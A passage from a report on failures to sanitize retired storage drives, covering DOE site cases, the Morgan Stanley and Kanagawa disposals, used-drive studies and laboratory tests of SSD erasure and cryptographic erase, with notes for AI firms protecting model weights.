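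Even if she had finished in time, this check would have covered only the broker, and a permitted broker can still export an uncleared drive. The inspectors describe no attempt by Westinghouse to look for drives in the shipment. An inventory would have helped only if it listed each computer's internal drives, since a line reading "40 computers" would not show whether any of them contained drives.

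### Destroying the recovered equipment

In October 1999, Westinghouse bought back all the computer equipment at Allied and sent it to West Columbia, South Carolina, for shredding. Company officials said they witnessed the shredding. By the time of the inspection, Westinghouse had paid Allied more than $59,000, including over $9,000 for withdrawing the China shipment, and had not yet agreed on a final settlement. It had already spent at least $18,000 more than it earned from the original sales.

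Shredding the recovered drives ended the risk that someone would read them, but it also destroyed the best evidence of what the site had released. Outside the sample, nobody could count the uncleared drives, trace them to the departments that had failed to clear them, or identify everyone whose records they held.

Westinghouse also hurt the site by destroying the drives, because it gave up the chance to show that they were clean. DOE's Savannah River managers asked the inspectors to state that they had found no case of classified information leaving the site. The Office of Inspector General had found no such evidence, but it said it could not conclude whether classified information had left, because Westinghouse had destroyed equipment without examining it and the site had sold thousands of other items.

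DOE's Savannah River managers defended the decision to destroy the computers by citing an analysis from the time that found destruction the cheapest option. Examining everything would have taken a lot of labour, and uncleared drives are a risk while they are in storage. But Westinghouse could have removed the drives, recorded their serial numbers and locked them up until investigators decided which to examine. It could have shredded the rest of the equipment immediately.

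In a similar case, Sandia National Laboratories, another DOE site, recovered the computer it had sold and could still examine it. According to the Department of Energy, Sandia sold the retired supercomputer, including its hard drives, for $30,888 in September 1998. It bought the machine back for $88,888 in July 1999 after concerns that it might go to China, then put it in storage.

An AI company that recovers drives sold by mistake would face the same choice. If it shreds them immediately, nobody can copy any weights they hold, but the company may never learn whether a model was exposed or whether it needs to trace other drives from the same batch.

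### Whether to shred everything

Westinghouse next asked to shred all surplus computer equipment, and a DOE property official approved the plan on November 2, 1999. The contractor used a large machine of the kind scrapyards use for old cars.

Westinghouse argued that deciding which items were a security risk took too many staff hours. The site's chief financial officer added that sorting the components would be labour-intensive and that the equipment had little resale value, partly because it was not ready for the year 2000 date change. Staff had recently failed to separate safe equipment from unsafe, and the mistake had already cost more than the whole Allied contract brought in. Shredding everything meant staff no longer had to judge which machines were safe to sell.

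The Office of Inspector General also found that DOE's rules did not require destroying all surplus equipment and normally called for selling non-sensitive items at a fair price. Printers and plotters were among the items already shredded or waiting to be shredded. More than 2,100 personal computers were also boxed in warehouses awaiting destruction, though staff had tested each one and found that it worked. They were old models, but the site could still have sold their monitors and keyboards without exposing any files.

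Shredding would not have fixed the problem of missing equipment either, because Westinghouse could not find 30 of the security system's disks. It needed a record of each drive, whether it planned to sell or destroy it.

Westinghouse had dropped the policy by the time the inspectors published their report. The site's manager expected to sell monitors, keyboards, cables and printers, and would probably destroy computers' central units and storage media. Selling equipment that clearly held no data was sensible, but printers were a less obvious case because some have their own memory. An AI company could likewise resell a server's chassis and shred its drives, provided it also dealt with the flash chips on the circuit boards.

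### Similar problems at other DOE sites

Auditors also found data on surplus computers at DOE headquarters. For GAO's *Safeguarding of Data in Excessed Department of Energy Computers* (2001), they randomly sampled 40 of about 700 surplus computers at a headquarters building in Germantown, Maryland, and could read the drives of 26. Three of the 26 still held readable information, including official correspondence and a potentially sensitive research proposal from an industrial partner. On another three, staff had tried to clear the drive but left recoverable data.

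Thirteen of the other 14 computers had hardware faults, and one was incompatible with the test software. None of the 14 can count as clean, because a computer that won't start may still have a readable drive.

GAO also surveyed ten major DOE facilities. Only one complied with the property rules, four used clearing methods that left data recoverable, and seven failed to meet the certification requirement. GAO recommended that DOE require independent verification before computers became surplus. DOE agreed, but said GAO's auditors had told the department that they found no sensitive information on the headquarters machines. GAO disputed this and noted that its staff had not thoroughly examined the remaining text, since that was not the purpose of the test.

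In February 2004, the Department of Energy (DOE) issued a notice requiring sites to document how they sanitized each drive and to check a random sample of computers before release. The Idaho laboratory did not implement the notice. As a result, one computer in a pallet it auctioned in October 2004 still had personal information on its drive, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Excessing of Computers Used for Unclassified Controlled Information* (2007). A person with a criminal history later obtained the computer and kept the drive until officials recovered it in June 2006. A criminal investigation found no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

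The laboratory's contractor had never added the notice to its internal procedures. After a new contractor took over, DOE officials needed about 16 months to add the requirements to its contract. During this period, staff did not check surplus fax machines and copiers for stored data. The inspectors also found a wooden box outdoors holding both demagnetized and unsanitized drives. The box had been there for at least two years, secured by a padlock on a fitting that anyone with a screwdriver could remove.

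### Hanford's missing records

More than two decades after the Savannah River sales, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found some of the same weaknesses at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State. Its report, *Property Management at the Hanford Site* (2022), covers property records from October 2015 to September 2020, when the contractor Mission Support Alliance handled most of the site's surplus equipment.

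The inspectors randomly selected 95 computers and other devices with memory. For 61 of them (64%), the contractor had no evidence that it had sanitized or destroyed the hard drive. It had sent 52 of those 61 to places where they would probably be resold. If evidence were also missing for 64% of all 9,615 such items whose classification the inspectors reviewed, that would be more than 6,000 items.

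This test checked records, not the contents of drives as the Westinghouse inquiry at Savannah River had. Staff may have wiped some of the 61 without recording it, but once the equipment had been sold, DOE could no longer tell which ones.

DOE had an earlier warning in fiscal year 2016, when its own finance staff asked the contractor for sanitization records for ten items and found that nine were missing. DOE took no action, and the finance staff did not check these records in later years because they considered other property problems more important. A DOE official told the Office of Inspector General that spot checks had always found the records in place, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 result. When DOE reviewed the paperwork for disposing of a computer, it did not ask for the sanitization record and accepted the contractor's verbal assurance that one existed.

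The contractor had also left computers out of its program for high-risk property because it concluded that the federal rules did not apply to them, but the inspectors found no such exemption. The contractor's procedures did not specify which documents belonged in a disposal file, so only some files had evidence of sanitization. At Savannah River, property staff had likewise handled sensitive computers as ordinary scrap and sold them without proof that anyone had cleared the drives.

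A new contractor took over in January 2021 and adopted the same procedures, which it had not updated by that October. DOE accepted the inspectors' recommendations and set June 2022 as the target for corrections. Cary (2022), in *Feds find Hanford sloppy in disposal of sensitive items*, reported that DOE was also starting monthly visits by one of its property administrators to physically review surplus equipment. Such visits can catch a computer with no tag or paperwork, but someone would still have to read a tagged computer's drive to tell whether it is empty.

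## Morgan Stanley's resold drives and studies of second-hand storage

In 2016, the US bank Morgan Stanley shut down two data centres and hired a moving company to dispose of the equipment. The company could not erase hard drives, and some that still held customers' records later turned up on an internet auction site. In 2019, a Japanese prefecture lost data when an employee of the company hired to dispose of its drives stole some and sold them online.

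Two US regulators penalized Morgan Stanley, which settled both cases without admitting or denying their findings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a $60 million penalty. Its *Consent Order* (2020) faulted the bank for choosing and monitoring its contractor poorly and for keeping no proper inventory of the customer data on the devices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, imposed a $35 million penalty on the bank's brokerage arm. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) gives a much more detailed account than the OCC's order.

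### A moving company hired to erase drives

The moving company had bid for the job together with an electronics recycler that the SEC calls IT Corp A. Under the 2014 contract, the mover would collect the equipment, and IT Corp A would wipe or demagnetize it and resell it. Morgan Stanley would get 60–70% of the resale money, an inventory of the collected devices, a report on what happened to them, and certificates of destruction where relevant.

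However, Morgan Stanley formally approved only the mover, and approved it to do the work without a subcontractor. The mover had no experience destroying data. Morgan Stanley knew this, since its own 2013 risk assessment listed the mover's services as including "local trucking, storage and long distance moving".

The mover handled about 4,900 devices from Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. Many held no data, but 53 were storage arrays with about 1,000 hard drives in total. The mover also took about 8,000 backup tapes.

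At first, the work went roughly as planned. IT Corp A tracked the devices in a database through collection, wiping and resale. Morgan Stanley had direct access to the database, but nobody at the firm looked at it. Early in the project, the mover stopped using IT Corp A, so the database updates and certificates of destruction stopped too. Anyone at Morgan Stanley monitoring either would have noticed.

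The mover then offered the drives to another company, IT Corp B, and claimed that Morgan Stanley was auctioning them, though there were no other bidders. IT Corp B could destroy data, but the mover never asked it to, and IT Corp B believed the drives had already been wiped. It resold them. Meanwhile, Morgan Stanley kept paying the mover's bills for wiping and demagnetizing.

The firm also ignored its own advice on moving storage arrays. Its arrays split data across several drives, so a buyer needs most of the drives, in the right order, to read anything. Company policy therefore advised against moving several drives from one array together without secure transport. But the drives left the data centres still in their shelves, and IT Corp B sold them that way.

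On October 25, 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley. He had bought some of the drives at an online auction and could read the firm's data on them. Morgan Stanley bought them back and began an investigation. In June 2021 it obtained 14 more drives from another buyer, and 13 of those held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. The vast majority of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order in September 2022.

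By March 2017, Morgan Stanley knew of problems with the mover's record-keeping, but it did not review the mover's other work. In May, the bank lowered its rating of the risk from "Moderate" to "Low".

### Missing branch devices and late encryption

Morgan Stanley also lost track of smaller devices at its local branches. The devices stored fragments of recently opened documents so that staff did not have to fetch the documents from a data centre each time. The firm retired about 500 of these devices in 2019 and realized in February 2020 that four were missing. In 2021 it checked its records for every branch device it had ever used and could not find another 38 devices.

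The devices could encrypt their data, but Morgan Stanley did not turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the manufacturer's software limited encryption to newly written data, so older files stayed readable until they were overwritten. All 42 missing devices may have held unencrypted customer data.

Cryptographic erase would therefore have left the older files readable. An accurate record that encryption was on when a device left the branch would not have shown whether those files were safe. The owner needs evidence that encryption was working before the first sensitive file reached the drive.

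### Drives stolen before destruction

The prefectural government of Kanagawa, next to Tokyo, leased servers from Fujitsu Leasing. In spring 2019 the leasing company removed the drives and hired the disposal company Broadlink to deal with them. *Challenges of erasing data from HDDs and SSDs* (Uehara, 2021) reports that about 500 drives went back to the leasing company and that a Broadlink employee took and resold 18.

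The 18 drives held 3 TB each and contained unencrypted government files. *Risks of information leaks from hardware and how to deal with them* (Hayashi, 2021) describes how the head of an IT company bought nine of them at auction, ran data-recovery software and found what looked like official documents. Hayashi writes that the buyer told a newspaper, which contacted the prefecture, but The Japan Times (2019) reported that he contacted the prefecture himself. Nine drives were still missing when officials disclosed the theft on December 6, 2019, but the prefecture later recovered all 18, according to StorageNewsletter's *Kanagawa Prefectural Government Retrieves All Unencrypted Disk Drives Lost in Auction*.

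All the organizations involved were certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Hayashi concludes that they still managed the risk poorly and did not check the disposal process well enough. The lease made checking harder because the prefecture did not own the drives and had not hired the company handling them. The Japan Leasing Association's *Handling of ended-lease equipment with storage media* (2020) reports that 97.6% of government bodies in Japan use leasing.

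A rule requiring staff to witness destruction would help only if they followed it. Yokohama, the prefecture's capital, already had such a rule. City staff had to either have data erased while the equipment was still under the city's control or stay with the equipment from removal until the media were destroyed or erased. In October 2021, a contractor replaced the security cameras at a primary school and took away the old recorder with footage still on it. The following January, someone who had bought the recorder in an online auction contacted the education board. The city acknowledged in *Leak of personal information in school security camera replacement work* (2022) that staff had not followed the rule.

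Subcontracting is still causing similar problems. In August 2026, Tokushima Prefecture said that two external drives with about 460,000 personal records had probably been destroyed before anyone deleted the data. A leasing company had reported the drives missing in July, after the work passed to a subcontractor without the prefecture's approval, according to MLex's *Japan's Tokushima says drives with 460,000 personal data records likely destroyed* (2026). The prefecture could have confirmed the destruction if someone had recorded it for each drive.

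### What a destruction certificate proves

A certificate of destruction is a company's signed claim that it destroyed certain items. Its value as evidence depends on whether it identifies each item and whether the signer could know what happened to it.

Morgan Stanley received no such certificates for the drives after IT Corp A left the project. IT Corp B instead issued "certificates of indemnification", confirming only that it had taken the devices and accepted the risk of losing them. The mover emailed these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. They were on IT Corp B's letterhead, so a quick look would have revealed an unapproved subcontractor. The SEC also found that reading them would have shown that nobody was wiping the drives.

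The evidence that the 8,000 tapes were destroyed is not much better. When Morgan Stanley asked IT Corp B about them in January 2018, IT Corp B replied by email that it had sent the load for incineration in June 2016, under a different lot number from the one Morgan Stanley had given. Morgan Stanley has no other proof of the destruction.

Even a genuine certificate can omit important details. In 2015, IT Corp A shredded about 32,000 other backup tapes for Morgan Stanley and certified their destruction, but did not specify the method. Company policy required the vendor to destroy tapes within 24 hours of receiving them, and required random sampling of the destroyed tapes. The vendor missed the deadline, and Morgan Stanley neither took samples nor inspected the equipment. The certificates are decent evidence that the tapes were shredded, but they don't show how thoroughly.

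A more detailed certificate caused a different problem in 2017, when the mover disposed of 61 servers from Weehawken, New Jersey. Its first certificate covered the servers, but Morgan Stanley required one that identified each of their 244 hard drives. The serial numbers on the mover's new list did not match the firm's records, because each drive had more than one serial number and the two companies had written down different ones. By then the drives no longer existed, so nobody could check their labels. Morgan Stanley eventually matched the numbers with help from the manufacturers. It could have avoided the search by agreeing beforehand which number both companies would record at collection.

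In a theft like the one in Kanagawa, a certificate can be wrong even if the person who signs it is honest. Suppose a manager at a disposal company receives a list of 500 drives, watches the shredder run and certifies that the company destroyed the batch. If a colleague has already removed 18, the certificate is false for those 18. Adding serial numbers doesn't fix this if the manager copies them from the delivery list. Someone other than the thief has to read the number on each drive just before it goes into the shredder.

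### What researchers found on used drives

In both the Morgan Stanley and Kanagawa cases, the owner learned of the leak because a buyer looked at the drives and reported what was on them. Researchers have been buying used drives to check for leftover data since around 2000. In the best-known early study, published in 2003, Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought 158 drives for less than $1,000 from eBay and other sellers. Of the 129 that worked, 28 showed little or no attempt at erasure. Only 12 drives were properly sanitized, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*.

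Their method, which required no laboratory, was to copy each drive and search the copy, including areas that no longer belonged to any visible file. Sellers had formatted roughly 60% of the drives, but formatting changed very little of what was on them. Garfinkel (2004), in *Remembrance of Data Passed*, calculated that on a 10 GB drive, the format command wrote to only 21,541 of about 20 million sectors, or 0.1%. One drive he bought for $5 appeared to contain only three system files, but 94% of its sectors held data, including lists of drug names that seemed to come from a medical system.

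Garfinkel kept buying drives, and by 2005 he had 236, of which 176 worked. His *New Directions in Disk Forensics* (2006) reports that only 33 of the working drives had been properly cleared. He traced some of the drives to their former owners and contacted 20 organizations to find out what had gone wrong. The most common cause he could establish, in five cases, was that the owner had trusted someone else with the machine and that person had let them down. Three cases were due to poor training and two to indifference, and in seven he could not find the cause.

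One drive came from a Chicago bank's cash machine and held a year of transactions with more than 3,000 card numbers. The bank had hired a contractor to upgrade its machines, and the contractor had hired a subcontractor. Both the bank and the contractor assumed that someone would sanitize the drives, but the contract did not specify how, and nobody checked that it was done. Morgan Stanley's contract was better because it at least called for wiping, but Morgan Stanley also relied on a subcontractor whose work it never checked.

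Later researchers bought drives from a wider range of sellers. *Is Your Data Gone?* (2015) summarizes work by Valli and Woodward on drives from large corporations. ITPro's *Two-thirds of used disc drives on Craigslist and eBay contain sensitive data* covers a study by Blancco, which sells erasure software. Action Fraud, a British police service, publicized another study, which Blancco ran with Ontrack. The University of Hertfordshire examined drives for Comparitech, a consumer technology website.

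| Study | Drives examined | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel, to 2005 | 176 working drives | eBay, computer shops and swap meets | 81% not properly cleared |
| Valli and Woodward, 2007 | 84 | Large corporations | 27% exposed significant sensitive data |
| Blancco, 2016 | 200 | eBay and Craigslist | 67% held personal data, 11% sensitive company data |
| Blancco and Ontrack, 2018 | 159 | eBay, in four countries | 42% held sensitive data |
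| University of Hertfordshire | 200 | Online markets, shops and auctions in the US and UK | 59% still held data |

These percentages do not show a trend because the researchers counted different things. A drive with one holiday photo would count as holding data, but not as exposing significant sensitive data. Accounts of a single study can also differ. Paben (2019), in *Study finds sensitive data remains on used drives*, reported that 15% of the drives in the Blancco and Ontrack study held personally identifiable information, which would be about 24 drives. Action Fraud's wording suggests 15% of the 42% that held sensitive data, or about 10 drives.

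The samples are also a poor guide to how often data centres fail to erase drives. Researchers can buy only drives that people sell, so a company that shreds every drive never appears in the results. Most of the drives probably came from home or office computers, whose owners may never have had an erasure procedure. Valli and Woodward's corporate drives are a closer comparison, and 27% is still a high rate. But the sample was small and is now nearly 20 years old.

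Blancco sells data-erasure software, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its figures may still be right, and the university's 59% is in the same range. But that interest is a reason to check how a study counted before relying on its headline number, especially as Comparitech commissioned the university study.

Data found on a drive does not always show who failed to erase it. *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) cites a researcher named Westman who found other people's data on USB drives sold as new. A buyer who finds a company's files has evidence of a leak but may need the serial number and sales records to trace how it happened.

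### Data left on drives that passed a full read

Earlier studies mostly examined the data that a drive returned through its ordinary interface. In *Usefulness of digital forensic investigation focusing on digital evidence recovery*, Shimogaito (2024) searched areas of the drives that this method cannot reach. Between May and August 2024, he bought 16 used hard drives in Japan and the United States that the sellers had advertised as erased.

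He started with a read-back check, reading each drive through its own interface to look for old data. Twelve of the 16 passed, because every sector that a computer could address held the same meaningless value. Three others appeared to have been erased and then formatted, and the last had only about 1.8 MB of nonzero data. An ordinary buyer would have found no user files on any of them.

All 16 drives used shingled recording, which fits more data on a disk by overlapping the tracks. Changing one track can disturb its neighbour, so the drive needs extra space to move data around. A computer can't address some of that space, so overwriting every available address may leave old data there. The drives had 5% to 56% more physical space than advertised. The 1 TB models had at least 52 GB of extra space, enough for 52 billion model weights at 8 bits each.

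Shimogaito read these areas using equipment that communicates with a drive's firmware. He found leftover data on 12 of the 16 drives. He counts eight with unencrypted user data in the text, but his table marks nine. Either way, at least six of the 12 drives that had passed the read-back check still held unencrypted data. The files included confidential business documents and a scanned driving licence, and he recovered 2,799 PDFs from one drive.

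This evidence is preliminary. The paper was not peer reviewed, and Shimogaito runs a data-recovery company. He withheld the exact procedure to prevent misuse, so other researchers cannot repeat the work from the paper alone. He tested only 2.5-inch drives, none made after 2020. Conventional hard drives have much less spare space, about 1% by his estimate, and normally keep no user data in it. Still, this small sample shows that some drives can pass a read-back check while holding thousands of files.

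He found nothing on two drives that he believes the previous owners had erased with a stronger built-in command. This suggests the command can reach the hidden areas, though he cautions that its performance on shingled drives is uncertain. On solid-state drives, faults in the erase commands can also leave data behind.

### Which checks would have caught each failure

Three checks could have exposed these failures earlier, but they would not have worked equally well in both cases.

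| Check | Morgan Stanley's 2016 disposal | Kanagawa's stolen drives |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the serial numbers of removed drives with those of drives erased or destroyed | Yes, soon after IT Corp A's records stopped | Yes, if an independent person read the numbers at the shredder |
| Witness the destruction or erasure | Yes, because there was no erasure to witness | Yes, if the witness stayed with the drives from removal onward |
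| Buy drives on the open market and examine them | Probably, if the buyer knew where to look | Probably not, with only 18 drives sold through an auction site |

Comparing serial numbers would have been the easiest check for Morgan Stanley. A list of about 1,000 drives fits in a spreadsheet, and the firm could have withheld payment for any drive without a matching record. It would have needed to compare the list with both the certificates and the wiping database, because IT Corp A issued certificates only for devices it destroyed. Matching serial numbers would not have shown whether the wiping worked, so someone independent would still have had to examine some of the wiped drives.

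In the Kanagawa case, a witness at the shredder would have needed to know how many drives should arrive and which ones. Otherwise, if the employee had taken the 18 drives from a storeroom the night before, the witness would have watched 482 drives go into the machine and noticed nothing wrong.

Spot purchases are useful because the contractor doesn't choose which drives the buyer examines, but one clean purchase proves little. A dealer in Garfinkel's study supplied 18 properly cleared drives and seven that still held data, so a buyer who picked one of those 25 at random would have had a 72% chance of getting a clean one. A purchase also comes too late to prevent the leak, because the drive is already on sale. An owner can get much of the same benefit earlier by having an independent examiner choose and test drives from the contractor's finished stock before the batch is released.

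## Laboratory tests of erasing solid-state drives

Modern AI servers mostly use solid-state drives, which store data as electric charge in flash memory chips. Overwriting a file usually leaves the old copy in the chips, because the drive writes the new data somewhere else. Reading the drive through its own interface then shows only the new data, so researchers have taken erased drives apart and read the chips directly to find out what remains.

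### How flash drives redirect writes

A flash chip stores data in *pages*, typically 16 KB each, and groups hundreds of pages into a *block*. A drive can read or write a single page but can erase only a whole block (Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues, 2025, *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*). To change one page in place, the drive would have to copy the other pages out, erase the block and write everything back. This would be slow, and every erase wears out the cells a little.

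Drives avoid this with a *flash translation layer*, firmware that maps the addresses a computer uses to physical pages. When the computer changes some data, the firmware writes the new version to an empty page, points the address at it and marks the old page invalid. Later, in a process called garbage collection, it moves any valid pages out of a block and erases the block. The firmware delays garbage collection as long as possible, so invalid data may stay in the chips long after the owner deleted it.

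The firmware needs spare room to work this way, so a drive contains more flash than its advertised capacity. The firmware also stops using blocks that become unreliable, and these retired blocks may still hold data. A computer has no address for the spare or retired areas, but *Adaptive Privacy-Preserving SSD* (2025) warns that someone with administrator privileges could reach these unmapped blocks and potentially recover their data.

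A toy drive with four blocks of four pages each advertises 12 pages and keeps four spare. A confidential file fills addresses 9 to 12, and the owner writes zeros to every address in order.

| Stage | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Old data (1–4) | Old data (5–8) | The file (9–12) | Empty |
| Zeros written to 1–4 | Old data, no address | Old data (5–8) | The file (9–12) | Zeros (1–4) |
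| Zeros written to 5–8 | Erased, then zeros (5–8) | Old data, no address | The file (9–12) | Zeros (1–4) |
| Zeros written to 9–12 | Zeros (5–8) | Erased, then zeros (9–12) | The file, no address | Zeros (1–4) |

A read-back check of all 12 addresses now returns only zeros, but the whole file is still in block C. Anyone who removes the chip can read the file.

A second pass would solve the problem here, because the firmware would have to erase block C to make room for more zeros. Real drives are less orderly, since one block often contains both valid and invalid pages. If the firmware had retired block C after an error, no number of passes would reach it.

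### The 2011 experiment

In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested whether erasure methods designed for hard drives worked on flash. They filled drives with recognizable data, tried to erase it and then searched the chips for what was left (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*).

The researchers' marker was an 88-byte pattern, repeated five times in each 512-byte sector. It included a sequence number, a checksum and a label for the pass that wrote it. Some drives split data between chips or swapped the ones and zeros, but the regular pattern let the researchers reassemble it. Before testing the erase commands, they filled each drive several times so that markers would also reach as much of the spare area as possible.

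After each erasure, the researchers dismantled the drive and read its chips with equipment that bypassed the translation layer. The equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200 and take only moderate skill, so an attacker with a discarded drive could afford the same method.

The drives had 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. In a separate trial with 1,000 small files, the researchers found up to 16 old copies of some files, which the translation layer had made while moving data.

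#### Built-in erase commands

Many drives have a built-in command that tells the firmware to erase everything. The researchers tested the one in the ATA standard, which most drives for personal computers used at the time. Three of their 12 drives were USB devices that could not accept the command.

| Number of drives | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | Did not support the command |
| 1 | Encrypted its data, so the researchers could not verify the erasure |
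| 4 | Erased successfully |
| 2 | Erased only the first address unless the firmware had recently been reset, but correctly reported the failure |
| 1 | Reported success and kept all its data |

The last drive, which the paper calls Drive B, was the most worrying. It returned a success message after the erase command, but a computer could still open its file system. A disposal team that relied on that message as evidence would have released every file on the drive.

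The four successes also call for some caution, because only one was clearly a test of the marker method. Elsewhere, the paper says the other three drives encrypt their data, which would make the markers unrecognizable in the chips. The researchers may have judged those drives by whether the chips looked blank, since an erased chip looks blank whether or not its data was encrypted. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust a drive's erase command until someone has tested that particular implementation.

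#### Overwriting whole drives

The researchers also overwrote eight drives that did not encrypt their data, labeling each pass differently so they could count how many generations of data were left in the chips. Two passes were enough to erase the old data in most cases, much as in the toy example.

Drive A was an exception, with about 1 GB, or 1% of its data, left after 20 passes. On Drive C, a commercial tool running a four-pass military standard erased everything when the researchers had filled the drive in order, but left one marker when they had filled it in random order. Operators seldom know the order in which a server wrote its files, so a method that depends on it is hard to rely on. Random writes were also slow, taking 58 to 140 hours per pass on four of the drives.

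#### Erasing single files

Erasing one file while keeping the rest of the drive was much less reliable. The researchers put different markers in a series of 1 GB files and overwrote each file using a different published procedure. None of the procedures erased the files in every trial. The worst result left about 76% of a file on a solid-state drive, and the best left 0.01%, or about 100 KB, which is enough to hold 3,000 32-byte encryption keys.

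Overwriting free space worked little better. The researchers deleted small files from a nearly full drive and overwrote the free space 100 times, but 79% to 87% of the deleted data remained. Deleting one model from a shared drive and overwriting the free space therefore isn't enough for an AI company to safely release the drive.

Wei and colleagues proposed changing the firmware to overwrite an old page with zeros in place, without erasing the block. Buddhanoy and colleagues tried this on modern chips, which stack cells in many layers, and found that it damages neighbouring data. In chips that store three bits per cell, it typically corrupted 5% to 13% of the bits on nearby pages. They developed a gentler version that reduced the damage to below 1%, but it was designed to remove only a little over 90% of the old data. According to *CertiFlash* (2026), the translation layer determines whose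 data share a block, so on drives that several customers share, erasing a block to remove one customer's data may mean moving another's first.

#### Degaussing

A degausser destroys data on a hard drive with a strong magnetic field. Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a degausser that the US National Security Agency had evaluated for hard drives. All the data survived, because flash stores data as charge rather than magnetism. The researchers had thought the field might damage the chips' circuits, but the chips still worked. If a facility disposed of both types of drive under a contract that called for "demagnetizing", its solid-state drives would remain fully readable.

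### What later tests have found

These results are 15 years old and come from only 12 drives. Most data-centre drives today use a newer interface, NVMe, with different firmware and commands. The experiment shows that an erase command can fail silently, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how often this happens on current drives.

NVMe's Format and Sanitize commands are easy to confuse. In *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage*, a talk for the Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA), Hatfield (2022) classes Format with simple overwriting, which may leave physical copies behind. Sanitize is meant to cover every physical location that could hold user data, including spare areas and data the drive moved after an error.

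Drives differ in which erasure commands they support. In a user-compiled *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support*, one Samsung 990 PRO reports that it can sanitize by erasing blocks or destroying its encryption key, but not by overwriting. Another drive in the list reports no sanitize operations. A disposal procedure that specifies one command for every drive may therefore fail on some of them.

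Later researchers have mostly studied ordinary deletion or individual chips. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) reports recovering all the data after ordinary delete and erase commands in Windows and Linux. This confirms that those commands are unsafe for disposal, but it provides little evidence about Sanitize. In *Data remanence on solid state storage*, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list called for someone to repeat the 2011 research on 2025 media, including NVMe drives. Until someone publishes such a test for a given drive model, its owner must rely mainly on the manufacturer's claim that Sanitize reaches the spare areas.

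#### Traces left after a block erase

Wei and colleagues looked for data that the drive had failed to erase. More recently, Buddhanoy (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, reported partial success in recovering data from blocks that commercial chips had erased.

A researcher stored a picture in a chip and baked it at 120°C for 30 minutes to imitate about nine months at room temperature. She then erased the block, filled the page with zeros and baked the chip again, this time at 150°C for an hour. Cells that had originally held a 1 retained traces of positive charge, which made them lose their new charge faster than the others. She could make the picture reappear by shifting the voltage that separates a 1 from a 0.

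In a recent Micron chip that stored one bit per cell, about 76% to 80% of the recovered bits matched the original, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The match was 62% to 69% in an older chip from another maker. In a worn chip that stored two bits per cell, the researcher tried to recover only one of the two, and about 65% matched. The recovered picture was recognizable but noisy, and recovered text was badly corrupted.

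At 80% accuracy per bit, about 51 bits of a 256-bit key would be wrong, and an attacker would not know which ones. If the errors were independent, only about one in six 8-bit model weights would be recovered intact. With 16 copies of the same key and independent errors, taking the majority value for each bit would leave only about one wrong bit, which an attacker could quickly find by trial and error.

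For most operators, this is a smaller risk than a faulty erase command. Buddhanoy worked with raw chips and unencrypted data, and her recovery tests did not cover chips that store three bits per cell, which many modern drives use. An attacker would also need physical access to bake the chips for the clearest result. But in some layers of a chip, traces of the picture showed without the second baking, and Buddhanoy warns that an attacker could recover these without physical access to the device. She reduced the traces in one type of chip by filling it with zeros and heating it before the final erase, though a single treatment lowered the match only from 65% to 60%. Encryption is a more practical defence, because the attacker would recover only a damaged copy of the encrypted data.

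Memory chips can also be reused after a drive is scrapped. Buddhanoy cites a forensic study that found recoverable user data on more than 12% of 614 USB drives sold as new. According to *In Search of Lost Data*, one suspected cause is that manufacturers buy used memory chips because they are much cheaper than new ones. Breaking up a drive for parts without destroying its chips could therefore put its old data into other products.

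### How cryptographic erase works

Cryptographic erase avoids having to find every old copy. On a self-encrypting drive, it works as follows:

1. The drive generates a random encryption key and stores it internally.
2. The drive encrypts all incoming data before writing it to the flash chips, and decrypts the data when a computer reads it.
3. If the owner sets a password, the drive can use it to protect the key, often by encrypting the key with a second one, called a wrapping key.
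4. When the owner orders an erase, the drive destroys the data key, or the wrapping key if nothing else can unlock the data key.
5. The drive creates a new key for future data. The old encrypted data may stay in the chips, but nobody can decrypt it.

Deleting the encryption key also protects data in the spare areas and retired blocks, since they only held encrypted data. The encrypting drive in the 2011 experiment took less than a second to erase, whereas overwriting a large drive can take hours or days.

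The method depends on several conditions, which Hatfield takes from an international storage security standard. The drive must encrypt all the sensitive data before recording it. Morgan Stanley's branch devices failed this condition because their encryption covered only new files. The encryption must have a strength of at least 128 bits, and the key must have at least 128 bits of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the key is. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, including any backup in a key-management system.

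Entropy matters because a long key can still be easy to guess. Suppose a faulty random number generator can produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows about the fault and can test a billion keys per second could try them all in about 18 minutes, even if each key is 256 bits long. At the same speed, trying 2¹²⁸ keys would take about 10²² years.

The firmware also has to carry out all these steps correctly, which an owner can't easily check. After a cryptographic erase, the old data looks like random noise even if a copy of the key survives elsewhere on the drive.

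Experts disagree on whether to erase the flash after a cryptographic erase. Hatfield, a Seagate engineer who edited the IEEE sanitization standard, considers the extra wipe unnecessary. Wei and colleagues thought it too optimistic to assume that manufacturers would destroy keys properly, given the bugs in their erase commands. They favoured a method that destroys the key, erases every block and then lets an examiner take the drive apart to confirm that the blocks were erased. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) also describes hybrid schemes that make up for the weaknesses of a single method.

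Hatfield is right if all the conditions hold. But an owner releasing drives that held model weights usually can't confirm those conditions, so running both the cryptographic erase and the block erase is worth the extra time. The block erase should still remove the data if a copy of the key survives, and any blocks it misses hold only encrypted data.

### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

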